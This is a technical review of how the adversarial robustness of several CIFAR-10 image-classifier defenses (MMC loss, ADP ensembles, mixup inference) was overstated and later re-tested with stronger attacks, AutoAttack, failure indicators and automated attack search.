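| Training | Clean accuracy | Untargeted PGD | Targeted PGD |
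|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.6% | 1% or less |
| Ordinary center loss | 92.8% | 4.3% | 1% or less |
| The 2018 predecessor | 92.4% | 9.7% | 1% or less |
| MMC, randomly placed centers | 92.3% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| MMC | 92.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Adversarial training | 83.7% | 47.8% | 69.8% |

Randomly placed centers gave most of the gain. Pang and colleagues took this as evidence that density by itself improves robustness and that good placement adds a little more.

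The search was much more thorough than the one for ensemble diversity. With 50 steps of 2/255, a pixel value could cross the permitted range six times. Pang and colleagues also tried 100 and 200 steps without finding a further drop in accuracy, and they repeated each attack from several random starting points. More computation of the same kind would probably not have changed the result.

Some of the figures still look odd. When the perturbation budget doubled to 16/255, the MMC network kept 17.5% accuracy under the untargeted attack while the adversarially trained network fell to 16.0%, so the network trained without adversarial examples appeared slightly more robust.

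The targeted attack was also sometimes stronger. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255, it cut the MMC network's accuracy to 15.1%, compared with 21.9% for the untargeted attack. An attacker who can choose any of 99 wrong classes should do at least as well as one who must reach a single class. The softmax networks in the same experiments show this reversal too, so the MMC loss was not the only cause. Still, the reversal means that the untargeted attack missed some adversarial examples.

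### What the original attack optimized

Tramèr and colleagues mistakenly say that the MMC paper has no adaptive analysis, but only in the appendix of their NeurIPS version. They also say there that the original evaluation used standard attacks that maximize cross-entropy.

In their section on adaptive attacks, Pang and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the MMC loss as the attack objective. Their untargeted attack maximizes the distance from the true center, and their targeted attack minimizes the distance to the center of the target class. The MMC rows of the table above come from these attacks. To show that this change mattered, they also trained an MNIST network with only two features and plotted the path of each attack over 50 steps. The adaptive attacks moved the image's features towards their goal much more efficiently than the cross-entropy attacks did.

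The released code may explain the misunderstanding. Its attack commands rely on a separate library that uses softmax cross-entropy by default, and according to the instructions, users must edit a function in that library by hand to get the adaptive version. Anyone who ran the commands without this edit would have run the standard attack. The instructions' example objective is minus the true class's score, which matches the untargeted attack described in the paper.

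Pang and colleagues had therefore adapted their attack to the new loss. The problems were the objectives they chose and the number of targets they tried.

### A higher loss with the same prediction

The untargeted attack's objective increases with any movement away from the true center, even if the movement does not change the prediction. One example has three classes, with centers at (10, 0), (−5, 8.66) and (−5, −8.66), and an image of the first class.

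| Position of the features | MMC loss for the true class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), the true center | 0 | correct |
| (2.4, 4.4), just across the boundary | 38.6 | wrong |
| (−5, 8.66), a wrong center | 150 | wrong |
| (30, 0) | 200 | correct |

Of these four positions, (30, 0) scores highest on the attack's objective, even though the features there are deeper inside the true class than before. The objective is not consistent, so even a perfect optimizer could return an image that the network classifies correctly.

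The gradient of the loss with respect to the features is z − μ_y, so an attack that maximizes the loss pushes the features further in whatever direction they already deviate from their center. Ten centers span only nine dimensions, and movement in any other dimension changes no prediction. If a network had 100 features and the deviation were random, those nine dimensions would hold on average only 9% of the deviation's squared length. Real deviations must often point towards another class, since the attack fooled the network on most images.

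The MMC paper contains a better objective. For a target class t, its appendix subtracts the two losses:

½‖z − μ_t‖² − ½‖z − μ_y‖² = z · (μ_y − μ_t)

This is negative exactly when the target center is nearer than the true one, which means the attack has succeeded. It is linear in the features and has no softmax. Pang and colleagues wrote that this form was the best choice for making the classifier predict a wrong label, but they used it only in the Carlini-Wagner attack. That attack looks for the smallest successful change in ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes).

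Those results look much less favourable to the defense. The untargeted attack needed an average change of 0.17 for the MMC network, compared with 0.07 for softmax cross-entropy and 0.63 for adversarial training. A change of length 0.17 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would move each value by about 0.003, a tenth of the budget in the PGD tests. The attack doesn't spread its changes evenly, so this doesn't prove that the images would have been misclassified within that budget. But the small average change made the 24.8% accuracy under PGD surprisingly high.

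### Saturated softmax

Tramèr and colleagues began with cross-entropy as the attack objective and looked at the logits, which for this defense are the negative squared distances to the centers. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others were near −200, far from the range of a typical classifier's logits.

The geometry of the centers predicts these values. When features lie exactly on their class's center, the logits are 0 for the true class and −222 for each of the other nine. When features reach only 90% of the way from the origin to the center, the logits are −1 and −201.

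Softmax turns a gap of 222 into a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁹⁷ for each wrong class. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has no positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, and the probability of the true class becomes exactly 1. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is

∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1 for the true class, and ∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ for each wrong class

Here z again stands for the logits. All ten values are then zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still move the image when the gradient is very small, but not when the gradient is zero.

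The gap has to shrink to about 103 before the probability of a wrong class is large enough for the computer to represent. If the features move in a straight line from their own center towards another, the gap is 222 × (1 − 2t) after they have covered a fraction t of the way. It falls to 103 at t = 0.27, more than halfway to the decision boundary at t = 0.5. Until then, cross-entropy gives the attack no direction. This problem doesn't arise for images whose features lie well away from their center, or move away after a random start, which is presumably why cross-entropy attacks still worked on many of them.

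Defensive distillation, an older defense, produced similarly extreme logits, and Carlini and Wagner broke it by dividing the logits by a large constant. The division leaves every prediction the same but restores the gradient.

| Logits divided by | Gap | Probability of the true class | Probability of each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222 | 1 | 0 (stored value) |
| 10 | 22.2 | 0.999999998 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
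| 100 | 2.22 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on the MMC network, and accuracy fell from 24% to 18%. They found it worrying that such a trivial change helped at all. The attack still did not fully break the defense, perhaps because an untargeted search can still move toward a wrong class that it never reaches, as in the toy case by Gowal and colleagues. Cross-entropy also caused problems in attacks on other defenses. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, lists cross-entropy and PGD's fixed step size as two reasons why PGD can greatly overestimate robustness.

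### Aiming at every wrong center

The decision rule suggested the final attack. Since the network picks the nearest center, Tramèr and colleagues took each wrong class t in turn and minimized

‖z − μ_t‖²

This brought accuracy below 0.5% at ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, so the MMC network was no more robust than the network trained with softmax cross-entropy, whose accuracy was 1% or less under targeted PGD in the original tests.

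The distance to a target center is not a perfectly consistent objective either, because features far beyond the target center belong to the target class but score badly. However, it directs the search toward a fixed point. Once the features are within 7.5 of the target center, no other center can be nearer, so the attack has succeeded.

The original targeted attack used the same objective, apart from a factor of ½ that makes no difference to PGD, so the objective can't by itself explain the fall from 26.6% to under 0.5%. The clearest difference is that the original attack tried one target per image and the new attack tried all nine. If each attempt failed independently on 26.6% of images, four attempts would all fail on 0.266⁴ ≈ 0.5%. Attempts on the same image are not independent, because if one target fails, others may well fail too. But nine targets could plausibly account for most of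 the drop. Tramèr and colleagues do not report their attack's results with a single target, so differences in the number of steps or restarts may also have contributed.

They advise studying the attack loss carefully whenever a defense changes the training loss. Pang and colleagues had partly done this, and their untargeted and targeted results agreed to within two percentage points at the usual budget. But the two attacks were missing adversarial examples for different reasons, so this agreement did not confirm the results, though it could easily have seemed to.

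The re-attack does not measure robustness to random changes to the image, which the MMC loss improved in the original tests. Under moderate random noise, the MMC network classified 69.3% of images correctly, against 52.0% for softmax cross-entropy and 82.2% for adversarial training. Under random rotations of up to 30 degrees, it classified 87.2% correctly, against 83.5% for softmax cross-entropy and 76.0% for adversarial training. Using the MMC loss sacrificed almost no clean accuracy and took little extra computation.

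### Why the black-box tests agreed

Pang and colleagues also tested the MMC network with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient without access to the network's weights. SPSA adds a random pattern to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the original image, and compares the attack objective's values for the two results. Averaging over a batch of many patterns gives the estimate. The attack can make progress even when a defense has made the true gradient unusable.

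The gradient estimate is poor when the batch is small. For a linear objective with 3,072 inputs, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.2 with 128 patterns and about 0.85 with 8,192, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Accuracy under attack fell as the batch grew.

| Attack at ε = 8/255, ten steps | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA, batch of 128 | 57% | 69% |
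| SPSA, batch of 4,096 | 41% | 52% |
| SPSA, batch of 8,192 | 37% | 49% |
| White-box PGD | 36.0% | 48.7% |

As the batch grew, the black-box results approached the white-box ones. Pang and colleagues concluded that the robustness was real and not a product of gradient masking.

But SPSA used the same objectives as PGD. If it estimates the gradient well, the two attacks should reach similar results whether or not the objective is good. The test is fair evidence that the gradient of the MMC loss was accurate. It could not reveal that following this gradient was a poor way to fool the network, or that eight more targets were worth trying. A black-box test checks an objective only if it doesn't use that objective, for example by searching directly for images that change the predicted label.

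The comparison also stopped at ten steps. After 50 steps, white-box PGD reached 24.8% and 26.6%, more than ten points lower than even the largest SPSA batch reached.

### Other losses with class centers

The idea that compact classes resist attack predates the MMC loss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Encouraging Discriminative Features* (2018) combined the ordinary center loss with softmax cross-entropy. The paper reported that the resulting networks were substantially more robust to white-box and black-box attacks than networks trained with cross-entropy alone, and that adding the center loss to adversarial training improved robustness further.

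Pang and colleagues later tested the same combination and found hardly any benefit. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD was 4.3% with the center loss and 3.6% without it. The untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.07 in both cases. The center loss did better under SPSA with a batch size of 128, where accuracy was 6.0% with it and 1.2% without it, but that is a weak attack.

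The group's own 2018 defense had at most 1% accuracy under targeted PGD in the same tests. Another loss, which Weitao Wan and colleagues published in 2018, models each class as a cluster whose center and spread the network learns. It kept 37.6% accuracy after ten steps of targeted PGD but only 8.9% after 50, so a ten-step test alone would have made it look like a fairly successful defense.

This comparison adapted its attacks only to the MMC network's loss, so the figures for the other losses, though already low, may still be too high. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an attack on the ordinary center loss that targets every wrong class, or another independent test of the MMC loss without adversarial training. The Tsinghua group turned to hypersphere embedding, which constrains the features during adversarial training.

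## What the three ideas add to adversarial training

A method that fails by itself could still improve a network that adversarial training has already made fairly robust. Pang and colleagues reported that each of their three methods (ADP, the MMC loss and mixup inference) raised the accuracy of adversarially trained models under attack.

### Measuring an added benefit

Testing such a claim requires comparing two models that differ only in the added method. They need the same architecture, training images and adversarial training recipe, because a difference in any of these can change robust accuracy by more than the claimed gains.

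Each model must also be tested with an attack that works well on it. If two networks have a true robust accuracy of 44%, but the attack misses adversarial examples for 2% of the images on the ordinary network and 11% on the modified one, their measured accuracies will be 46% and 55%. The modification will then appear to improve robust accuracy by nine points when it has no effect.

Mixup inference is the easiest of the three to test in this way, because an evaluator can switch off the blending and attack the same weights. Testing ADP or the MMC loss requires training a second model.

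The attack used during training matters as well. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combined defenses were less robust than adversarial training alone, and k-winners-take-all is their clearest example. When they ran ordinary PGD on it for 400 steps, the loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. A network trained against such an attack does not learn to resist a better one. Under a better attack, the adversarially trained version, a ResNet-18, had 0.16% accuracy at ε = 8/255 instead of the reported 50.0%. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 without this defense, from *Fast is better than free*, later kept 43.2% accuracy at the same ε in an independent test. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had already found that another defense weakened adversarial training.

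### The reported gains

For ADP, Pang and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on batches that were half clean and half adversarial. They drew the perturbation budget at random between 0.01 and 0.05 and made the adversarial images with either FGSM or PGD.

| Training of the ensemble | FGSM, ε = 0.04 | BIM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP alone | 46.2% | 31.0% | 30.4% |
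| Adversarial training with FGSM | 39.3% | 19.9% | 24.2% |
| The same with ADP | 56.1% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 43.2% | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| The same with ADP | 52.8% | 34.0% | 36.2% |

Adding ADP to PGD training raised accuracy by 3.4 points under the PGD attack and by 9.6 points under the much weaker FGSM attack. Pang and colleagues concluded that the two methods complement each other. However, adding FGSM training to ADP lowered its accuracy under PGD from 30.4% to 26.7%. The BIM and PGD attacks also ran for only ten steps of ε/10, the same setting that had greatly overstated the robustness of ADP alone.

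For the MMC loss, Pang and colleagues trained 32-layer networks against ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. They trained one pair against targeted attacks and another against untargeted ones. The figures below are for 50 steps of untargeted PGD.

| Attack used in training | Training loss | Clean accuracy | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Cross-entropy | 83.7% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
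| Targeted | MMC | 83.0% | 53.5% | 45.1% |
| Untargeted | Cross-entropy | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Untargeted | MMC | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% |

With untargeted training, the gain at 8/255 is 1.1 points, small enough that another training run might reverse it. Pang and colleagues emphasized the larger gains under attacks that differ from the one used in training, such as untargeted PGD at 16/255.

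The largest of these gains is the least believable. When the perturbation budget doubles, the MMC network with targeted training loses only 8.4 points of accuracy, while its cross-entropy counterpart loses 31.8 and the other MMC network loses 27.3. At 16/255, the MMC network with targeted training had 44.7% accuracy under a targeted attack and 45.1% under the untargeted attack. The untargeted attack, whose objective was again the distance from the true class's center, must therefore have missed some adversarial examples.

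The Carlini-Wagner results don't have this problem, because that attack used the difference between the losses for two classes. With the MMC loss, the average ℓ2 change the attack needed rose from 0.63 to 0.85 under targeted adversarial training and from 0.68 to 0.73 under untargeted training. This is better evidence that the MMC loss helps. But an average can rise because a few images become much harder to attack, and this one doesn't measure accuracy at a fixed ℓ∞ budget.

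Tramèr and colleagues re-attacked only one of the three defenses in combination with adversarial training. This was mixup inference on its adversarially trained base network, and its advantage shrank to 1.4 points. They attacked ADP and the MMC loss only without adversarial training.

### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein tested both combined versions in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The paper introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as safe only if all four fail.

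- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is an untargeted version of PGD that chooses its own step size.
- Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the true class and a target class, again for nine targets.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes to the image and keeps those that improve its objective, with up to 5,000 queries to the network.

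The first three attacks use 100 steps per run. The targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range at once. It checks its progress at preset checkpoints, after 22, 41 and 57 of the 100 steps and more often after that. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving while the step size stayed the same, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. The search therefore starts broad and becomes more local. Because Auto-PGD sets the step size itself, an evaluator can't choose one that is too small, as happened with ADP.

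The DLR objective deals with the extreme logits that made cross-entropy useless on many images for the MMC network. In its untargeted form it is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the true class's lead over its closest rival, so the DLR is positive only when the network misclassifies the image. Multiplying every logit by the same number changes the numerator and the denominator equally and leaves the ratio as it was. For example, suppose the true class has a logit of −1 and the next two have −190 and −210. The DLR is −189/209, or about −0.90, and dividing all the logits by 100 gives the same value. Cross-entropy gives the attacker a usable gradient only after the division.

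The targeted form puts the target class's logit z_t in the numerator and replaces z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. Without this replacement, the loss would always be −1 when the target is the third-ranked class, leaving the attack no gradient to follow.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. Accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, and more than ten points lower for 13. For randomized defenses, they averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw can make them fail. They did not test mixup inference, but they tested ME-Net, another of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study. Its adversarially trained version was 26.3% accurate under attack, compared with a reported 52.8%.

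RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses, also uses AutoAttack for its standard score. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench covered more than 120 models and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy. The second figure is needed because AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples too. It left a k-winners-take-all network with 18.5% accuracy, and Croce and Hein reduced this to 8.0% on 500 images just by giving Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

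Models on a leaderboard differ in size and training data, so their scores do not isolate what a method adds to adversarial training. For example, the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests, with 59.5% robust accuracy, was trained with extra unlabelled images.

### The MMC loss under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein tested the released MMC network that was trained with untargeted adversarial training. The table compares it with the Mądry lab's adversarially trained network at ε = 8/255.

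| Attack | MMC with adversarial training | Mądry lab's network |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 44.8% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 43.5% | 44.3% |
| FAB, targeted | 44.1% | 44.8% |
| Square Attack | 49.7% | 53.1% |
| All four combined | 43.5% | 44.0% |
| Originally reported | 55.0% | 47.0% |

An evaluation that used only cross-entropy would make the MMC network look 12 points more robust than the Mądry lab's network. The other attacks remove this lead completely, and so does ordinary PGD with a different objective. With 100 steps of ε/4 and five restarts, PGD that maximized cross-entropy left the MMC network with 56.0% accuracy and the Mądry lab's network with 44.8%. When PGD instead maximized the difference between the highest wrong logit and the true one, the accuracies were 44.4% and 45.8%.

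Square Attack alone reduced the MMC network's accuracy below the 55.0% that Pang and colleagues had measured with full access to its weights. In their black-box test with SPSA, a similar network kept 69.6% accuracy, so a better black-box attack could have shown that the 55.0% figure was too high.

The two networks in the table are not a matched pair. The MMC network has 32 layers of ordinary width, while the Mądry lab's has 34 much wider ones, and its clean accuracy is 87.1% compared with 80.9%. Adversarial training often benefits from larger networks, so one could argue that the MMC loss helped the smaller network keep up. (Pang and colleagues gave 81.8% as the clean accuracy of their MMC network, so the released weights may come from a different training run.)

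The matched control is the network that Pang and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, which had 53.9% accuracy under PGD. Croce and Hein did not attack it, but they tested three other networks trained adversarially with cross-entropy, from the Mądry lab, *Adversarial Training for Free!* and *Fast is better than free*. The accuracy of these networks fell to between 2.9 and 4.7 points below their reported figures. If the control lost about as much, its accuracy would be roughly 50%, several points higher than the MMC network's. The MMC loss may therefore have made adversarial training worse, though this is only an estimate.

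Croce and Hein also attacked a 110-layer MMC network without adversarial training, for which Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% accuracy. Against Auto-PGD, the network kept 89.5% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy, 0% when it used the targeted DLR, and 0.5% when it used the untargeted DLR with five restarts. This independent result agrees with the attack by Tramèr and colleagues on the MMC loss and clarifies why the original evaluation failed. An attack can break the defense by targeting every class in turn, but an untargeted attack works almost as well if its objective compares the true class with the highest-scoring other class.

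### ADP with adversarial training

ADP did much worse. At ε = 0.02, AutoAttack reduced the adversarially trained ADP ensemble to 1.0% accuracy. Pang and colleagues had reported 34.0% under BIM, which Croce and Hein used for comparison, and 36.2% under PGD. Without adversarial training, the ADP ensemble's accuracy was 0%.

The main problem with the original attack was again that it ran for too few steps. Croce and Hein kept its PGD step size of ε/10 but ran 100 steps with five restarts, which reduced the combined ensemble's accuracy to 7.3%. Increasing the step size to ε/4 lowered it to 6.0%.

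The ensemble without adversarial training also shows why AutoAttack combines different kinds of attack. The gradient attacks broke it almost completely, but Square Attack left it with 88.6% accuracy. On the combined ensemble, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 29.5%, already lower than any figure in the original white-box tests.

The training recipe, as well as ADP, may be responsible for the 1.0%. Half of the images in each batch were clean, and the training budget could be as small as 0.01, whereas Yang and colleagues used a fixed budget of 8/255 when they adversarially trained ensembles without ADP. The combined ADP ensemble also classified 91.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 87.1% for the Mądry lab's much larger network, which suggests that the recipe never made the ensemble very robust. The fair control would be the ensemble Pang and colleagues trained with the same recipe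 but without ADP. It scored 32.8% in their tests, but Croce and Hein did not re-attack it.

ADP did better in a later test. In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) ran AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 on ensembles of eight ResNet-20 networks. Accuracy under attack was 35.5% for their ADP ensemble and 39.2% for their DVERGE ensemble. The ADP ensemble's clean accuracy was 82.1%, more than ten points below its usual level, and ADP alone has no robustness at this ε, so its training almost certainly included adversarial examples. But Deng and Mu did not test an ensemble with adversarial training alone, so the 35.5% can't show what ADP contributed. For comparison, Croce and Hein had measured 35.0% for another group's single ResNet-20, trained with a different form of adversarial training.

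Deng and Mu then trained the ADP ensemble further on adversarial examples made against the ensemble as a whole. They gave each example to one member, usually one that already handled it relatively well, and added a penalty for confident mistakes. Accuracy rose to 40.4%, but on CIFAR-100 the same procedure raised it only from 17.4% to 17.9%. Deng and Mu suggested that ADP works less well with many classes because it discourages members from becoming good at the same classes.

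Diversity may also compete with adversarial training. Yang and colleagues compared ensembles of five networks trained with both DVERGE and adversarial training against adversarial training alone. The combination had higher clean accuracy and resisted transferred examples better, but it was less robust to white-box attacks with larger budgets. They attributed this trade-off to the networks' limited capacity. Adversarial training makes the networks rely on features that small changes to the image can't easily alter, while DVERGE makes them learn different sets of fragile features, and learning more of one kind leaves less room for the other. They could shift the balance by reweighting the two training objectives. The same trade-off may not apply to ADP, because it diversifies predictions instead of features. Yang and colleagues did not report a combination of ADP with adversarial training alongside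 these results.

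## Diagnostic checks and automated attacks

A few extra runs of existing attacks could have exposed most of the errors in the three Tsinghua evaluations.

The easiest check is to plot accuracy against the number and size of the attack's steps. Accuracy should fall and then level off, and only the level part is worth reporting. ADP would have failed this check, since tripling the step size almost halved its reported accuracy. The MMC loss passed, because its accuracy did not change between 50 and 200 steps. The attack had converged, but it was optimizing a poor objective. For MI, a useful plot would have varied the number of steps, with new blends at each step, instead of the number of averaged perturbations.

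Accuracy should also fall towards zero as ε grows, so the MMC network's unusually small drop at 16/255 was a warning sign. ADP would probably have passed this check, because its attack took steps of ε/10, which grew with the budget. The main results for MI all use one budget. A similar base network without MI had zero accuracy at 50/255, so any remaining accuracy with MI at that budget would have been suspicious.

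Comparing attacks helps only if they differ substantially. Three of the seven attacks on ADP were nearly identical, and the black-box attack on the MMC network had the same objective as the white-box attack. Better comparisons were available for both defenses. Examples transferred from ordinary networks fooled ADP, and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed only small changes to fool the MMC network.

Finally, an adaptive attack should clearly beat an oblivious one, but for MI the gap of about six percentage points was suspiciously small. This check matters less for ADP and the MMC loss because they add no step at prediction time that an attacker could overlook.

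No single check would have caught all three errors. Carlini and colleagues had published guidelines for such checks in February 2019, but Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) write in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that researchers mostly neglected them because they are hard to apply systematically. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that weak evaluations still often hold back progress, even in research on small image perturbations.

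### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned some of this advice into six automatic measurements. Each tests for a particular fault in a gradient attack and has a suggested fix.

| Indicator | When it fires | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | Substitute a smooth function (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average gradients (EOT) |
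| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example on the way but returns a later image that fails | Keep the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The example fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Adapt the objective or the stand-in |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the objective |

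The evaluator computes the first two indicators on a small sample of images and fixes any problem before running the full attack. The next three use the record of that attack. If they show no problem and the attack still fails, the evaluator removes the limit on ε and repeats the attack on the sample.

Pintor and colleagues found the silent success fault in the versions of PGD in four widely used software libraries, so it may have inflated the reported robustness in many papers that relied on those libraries for their attacks.

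They tested the indicators on seven defenses, including ADP but neither MI nor the MMC loss. With ten steps of PGD, the ADP ensemble kept 48% accuracy on 100 images. Incomplete optimization fired on every image, and unconstrained failure on three of the ten images in the sample. After they raised the number of steps to 100, accuracy fell to 0%. (They give the budget as 0.031. That is odd, because 48% matches the original result at 0.01, and Pang and colleagues had already measured 30.4% at 0.02.)

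The warning was correct, but it would have appeared for almost any ten-step attack. Suppose an attack lowers its objective from 2.0 to 0.5 in five steps and then stops improving. The last ten steps account for none of the improvement in a 100-step run, but for all of it in a ten-step run, where they are the whole attack, so the indicator fires. For short attacks, the indicator is therefore in effect a rule that ten steps are too few to judge. The unconstrained failures probably have the same cause, since ten steps of 0.003 can change a pixel value by only 0.03, whatever the limit.

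The indicators might also have helped with the MMC loss, though nobody seems to have tried them on it. On a model trained with that loss, the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero for many images, which would trigger the first indicator. Pang and colleagues' untargeted attack has a usable gradient, but it can push features deeper into the true class. Removing the limit on ε would give it more room to do so, so unconstrained failure is the indicator most likely to reveal the problem.

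Pintor and colleagues considered two evaluations sound, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network, and no indicator fired for either. But when they applied Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting attack from AutoAttack, to six more recent robust models, the indicator for unconstrained failure fired for all six, and they concluded that these evaluations were unreliable. An automated search for attacks, described below, supports this conclusion for one of the models but not for at least two others.

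### Planting an adversarial example

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) removes this ambiguity by changing the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, which means an attack that doesn't find it is too weak.

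For each test image, their test works as follows:

1. Draw 999 random points inside the budget and one at a corner of it, where every pixel value has changed by the full ε.
2. Run the image and all these points through the network up to its last layer, and store the features.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the image and the inner points in one class and the corner point in a second class. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
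4. Move the decision boundary very close to the corner point, so that random guessing seldom finds the second class, and scale the outputs to the range of the original logits.
5. Run the original attack on this two-class model and record whether it reaches the second class within the budget.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues required a score of at least 0.95 and also ran a random search for comparison. If the random search does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy or the attack is poor.

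They applied the test to 13 defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, and 11 of the original evaluations failed, including those for MI and the MMC loss. ADP was not in the set, so neither of the two diagnostic methods covers all three Tsinghua defenses.

The MMC network has no ordinary last layer, so Zimmermann and colleagues assigned the inner points to one of its preset centers and the corner point to another, then trained a layer to map the features to these two centers. The original attack failed the test, and the improved attack passed. Because there was only one wrong class, trying too few targets can't explain the failure, which suggests that the objective or the search also contributed. It is less clear which objective they tested, because they used the original source code, and the released MMC code runs the standard cross-entropy attack unless the user edits a library by hand.

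The improved attack on MI scored higher than the original but still below 0.95. This agrees with what Tramèr and colleagues expected, that more computation would lower MI's accuracy further. However, Zimmermann and colleagues note that a good attack can fail a test that is too hard, so the score doesn't prove that a much better attack on MI exists.

The test also led to two new breaks. One defense, which uses a teacher network to guide training, had a reported accuracy of 60.15%, but its original attack scored only 0.04 on the test. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that some of the network's internal statistics kept changing during the attack. They froze the statistics and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 1.0, and accuracy fell to 1% or less.

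The other newly broken defense was a detector, for which they run the test twice. In the regular version the planted example must escape the detector, while in the inverted version the attack must find an example that the detector flags. An attack that does not account for the detector may pass one version by luck but should not pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that also imitated the internal features of a harmless image scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%. The same pair of tests would suit MI-PL, which still lacks a strong adaptive evaluation as a detector.

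Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One was of EMPIR, the voting ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues had attacked. Its original attack tried to move each image away from the class the model predicted instead of the true class, so it corrected the model's mistakes on some misclassified images. The test doesn't reveal this error because its two-class model classifies every starting image correctly. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an evaluation to be trustworthy. Failing discredits the evaluation but doesn't show that the defense is weak.

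### Can a program find adaptive attacks?

Both methods can show that an attack is weak, but someone still has to build a stronger one. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that this work "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses they studied.

Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that no fixed attack works against every defense. That claim doesn't cover a program that tries many attacks on a given defense and keeps whatever works. Most of the changes Tramèr and colleagues made also came from a fairly short list, which included using more steps, choosing another objective, removing a troublesome layer and targeting every class.

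Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a system that searches through such changes. It chooses from three groups of components:

- Eight attack algorithms, including PGD, Auto-PGD and Square Attack, with their step sizes, numbers of steps, restarts and gradient averaging.
- Five objectives, in targeted and untargeted forms, computed from logits or from probabilities.
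- Changes to the network used for computing the attack. The system can remove any layer whose input and output have the same shape, or use a smooth substitute when it computes the gradient.

The system first picks the network changes that make a standard attack most effective, but always checks the resulting images on the unmodified model. It then tries 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and objective on 100 images, using the results so far to choose the next combination. The best 16 are tested on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, and the system selects the best of the four. This takes 6,400 + 3,200 + 1,600 = 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 640,000 if all 64 combinations ran on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. The system sets aside the images on which the selected attack fools the model and repeats the search on the rest, until it has a sequence of three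 attacks.

Yao and colleagues compared the attacks discovered by their search with AutoAttack on 24 models. On ten of them, the discovered attacks lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, the two were about equally strong, though the discovered attacks typically ran twice as fast. The first four rows below use a budget of 4/255 and the others about 8/255.

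| Model | AutoAttack | Automated search | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, with other defenses | 4.1% | 3.9% | 4.0 hours |
| k-winners-take-all | 19.8% | 11.1% | 3.2 hours |
| The same, adversarially trained | 64.9% | 63.6% | 3.0 hours |
| The same, with up to 30 seconds per image | 64.9% | 17.7% | 25.8 hours |
| A 2019 detector that adds random noise | 6.3% | 3.1% | 8.4 hours |
| An adversarially trained model that can reject images, eight attacks | 77.6% | 26.9% | 11.0 hours |
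| An adversarially trained model with extra unlabelled images | 59.5% | 59.5% | 9.6 hours |

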